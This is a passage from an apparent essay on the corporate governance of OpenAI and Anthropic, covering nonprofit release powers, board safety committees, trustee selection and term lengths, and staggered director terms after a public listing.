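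More recent writing on OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's flotation mainly concerns legal powers. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, judged the final version a substantial improvement because the nonprofit can halt a model's release and company directors must put the mission first in safety decisions. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to set up a board committee on security and safety. Neither arrangement requires directors to serve for a particular length of time, although a committee with the power to stop a release will use it better if its members know the company.

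Other commentators doubt that structure alone can protect a mission. Gadinis argues that Anthropic's governance can protect its promises but cannot fulfil them, and that its weakest point is monitoring for failures. His examples include Enron and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where insiders knew about problems well before anyone outside did. On that view, a guardian's access to information matters more than years in office. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a podcast discussion with the Harvard law scholar Roberto Tallarita, also discusses how durable safety commitments are when they conflict with profit.

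In an interview with Stokel-Walker, Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If he is right, long single terms make each choice matter more, because a bad trustee would stay for years. Yearly renewal limits the damage, but only if the other trustees are good judges of character and willing to act.

Anthropic plans to give its directors staggered three-year terms once most of its founders have left, which also favours continuity. Companies once used such terms to defend against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, according to the Reuters article published by KSL. The plan suggests that Anthropic expects to need more protection from outside investors when the founders no longer provide it.

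No one seems to have published a proposal for how long an Anthropic trustee or an OpenAI Foundation director should serve. The closest is a footnote in which loops urges the trust to fill its empty seat on Anthropic's board, which the trustees could do without changing anyone's term.
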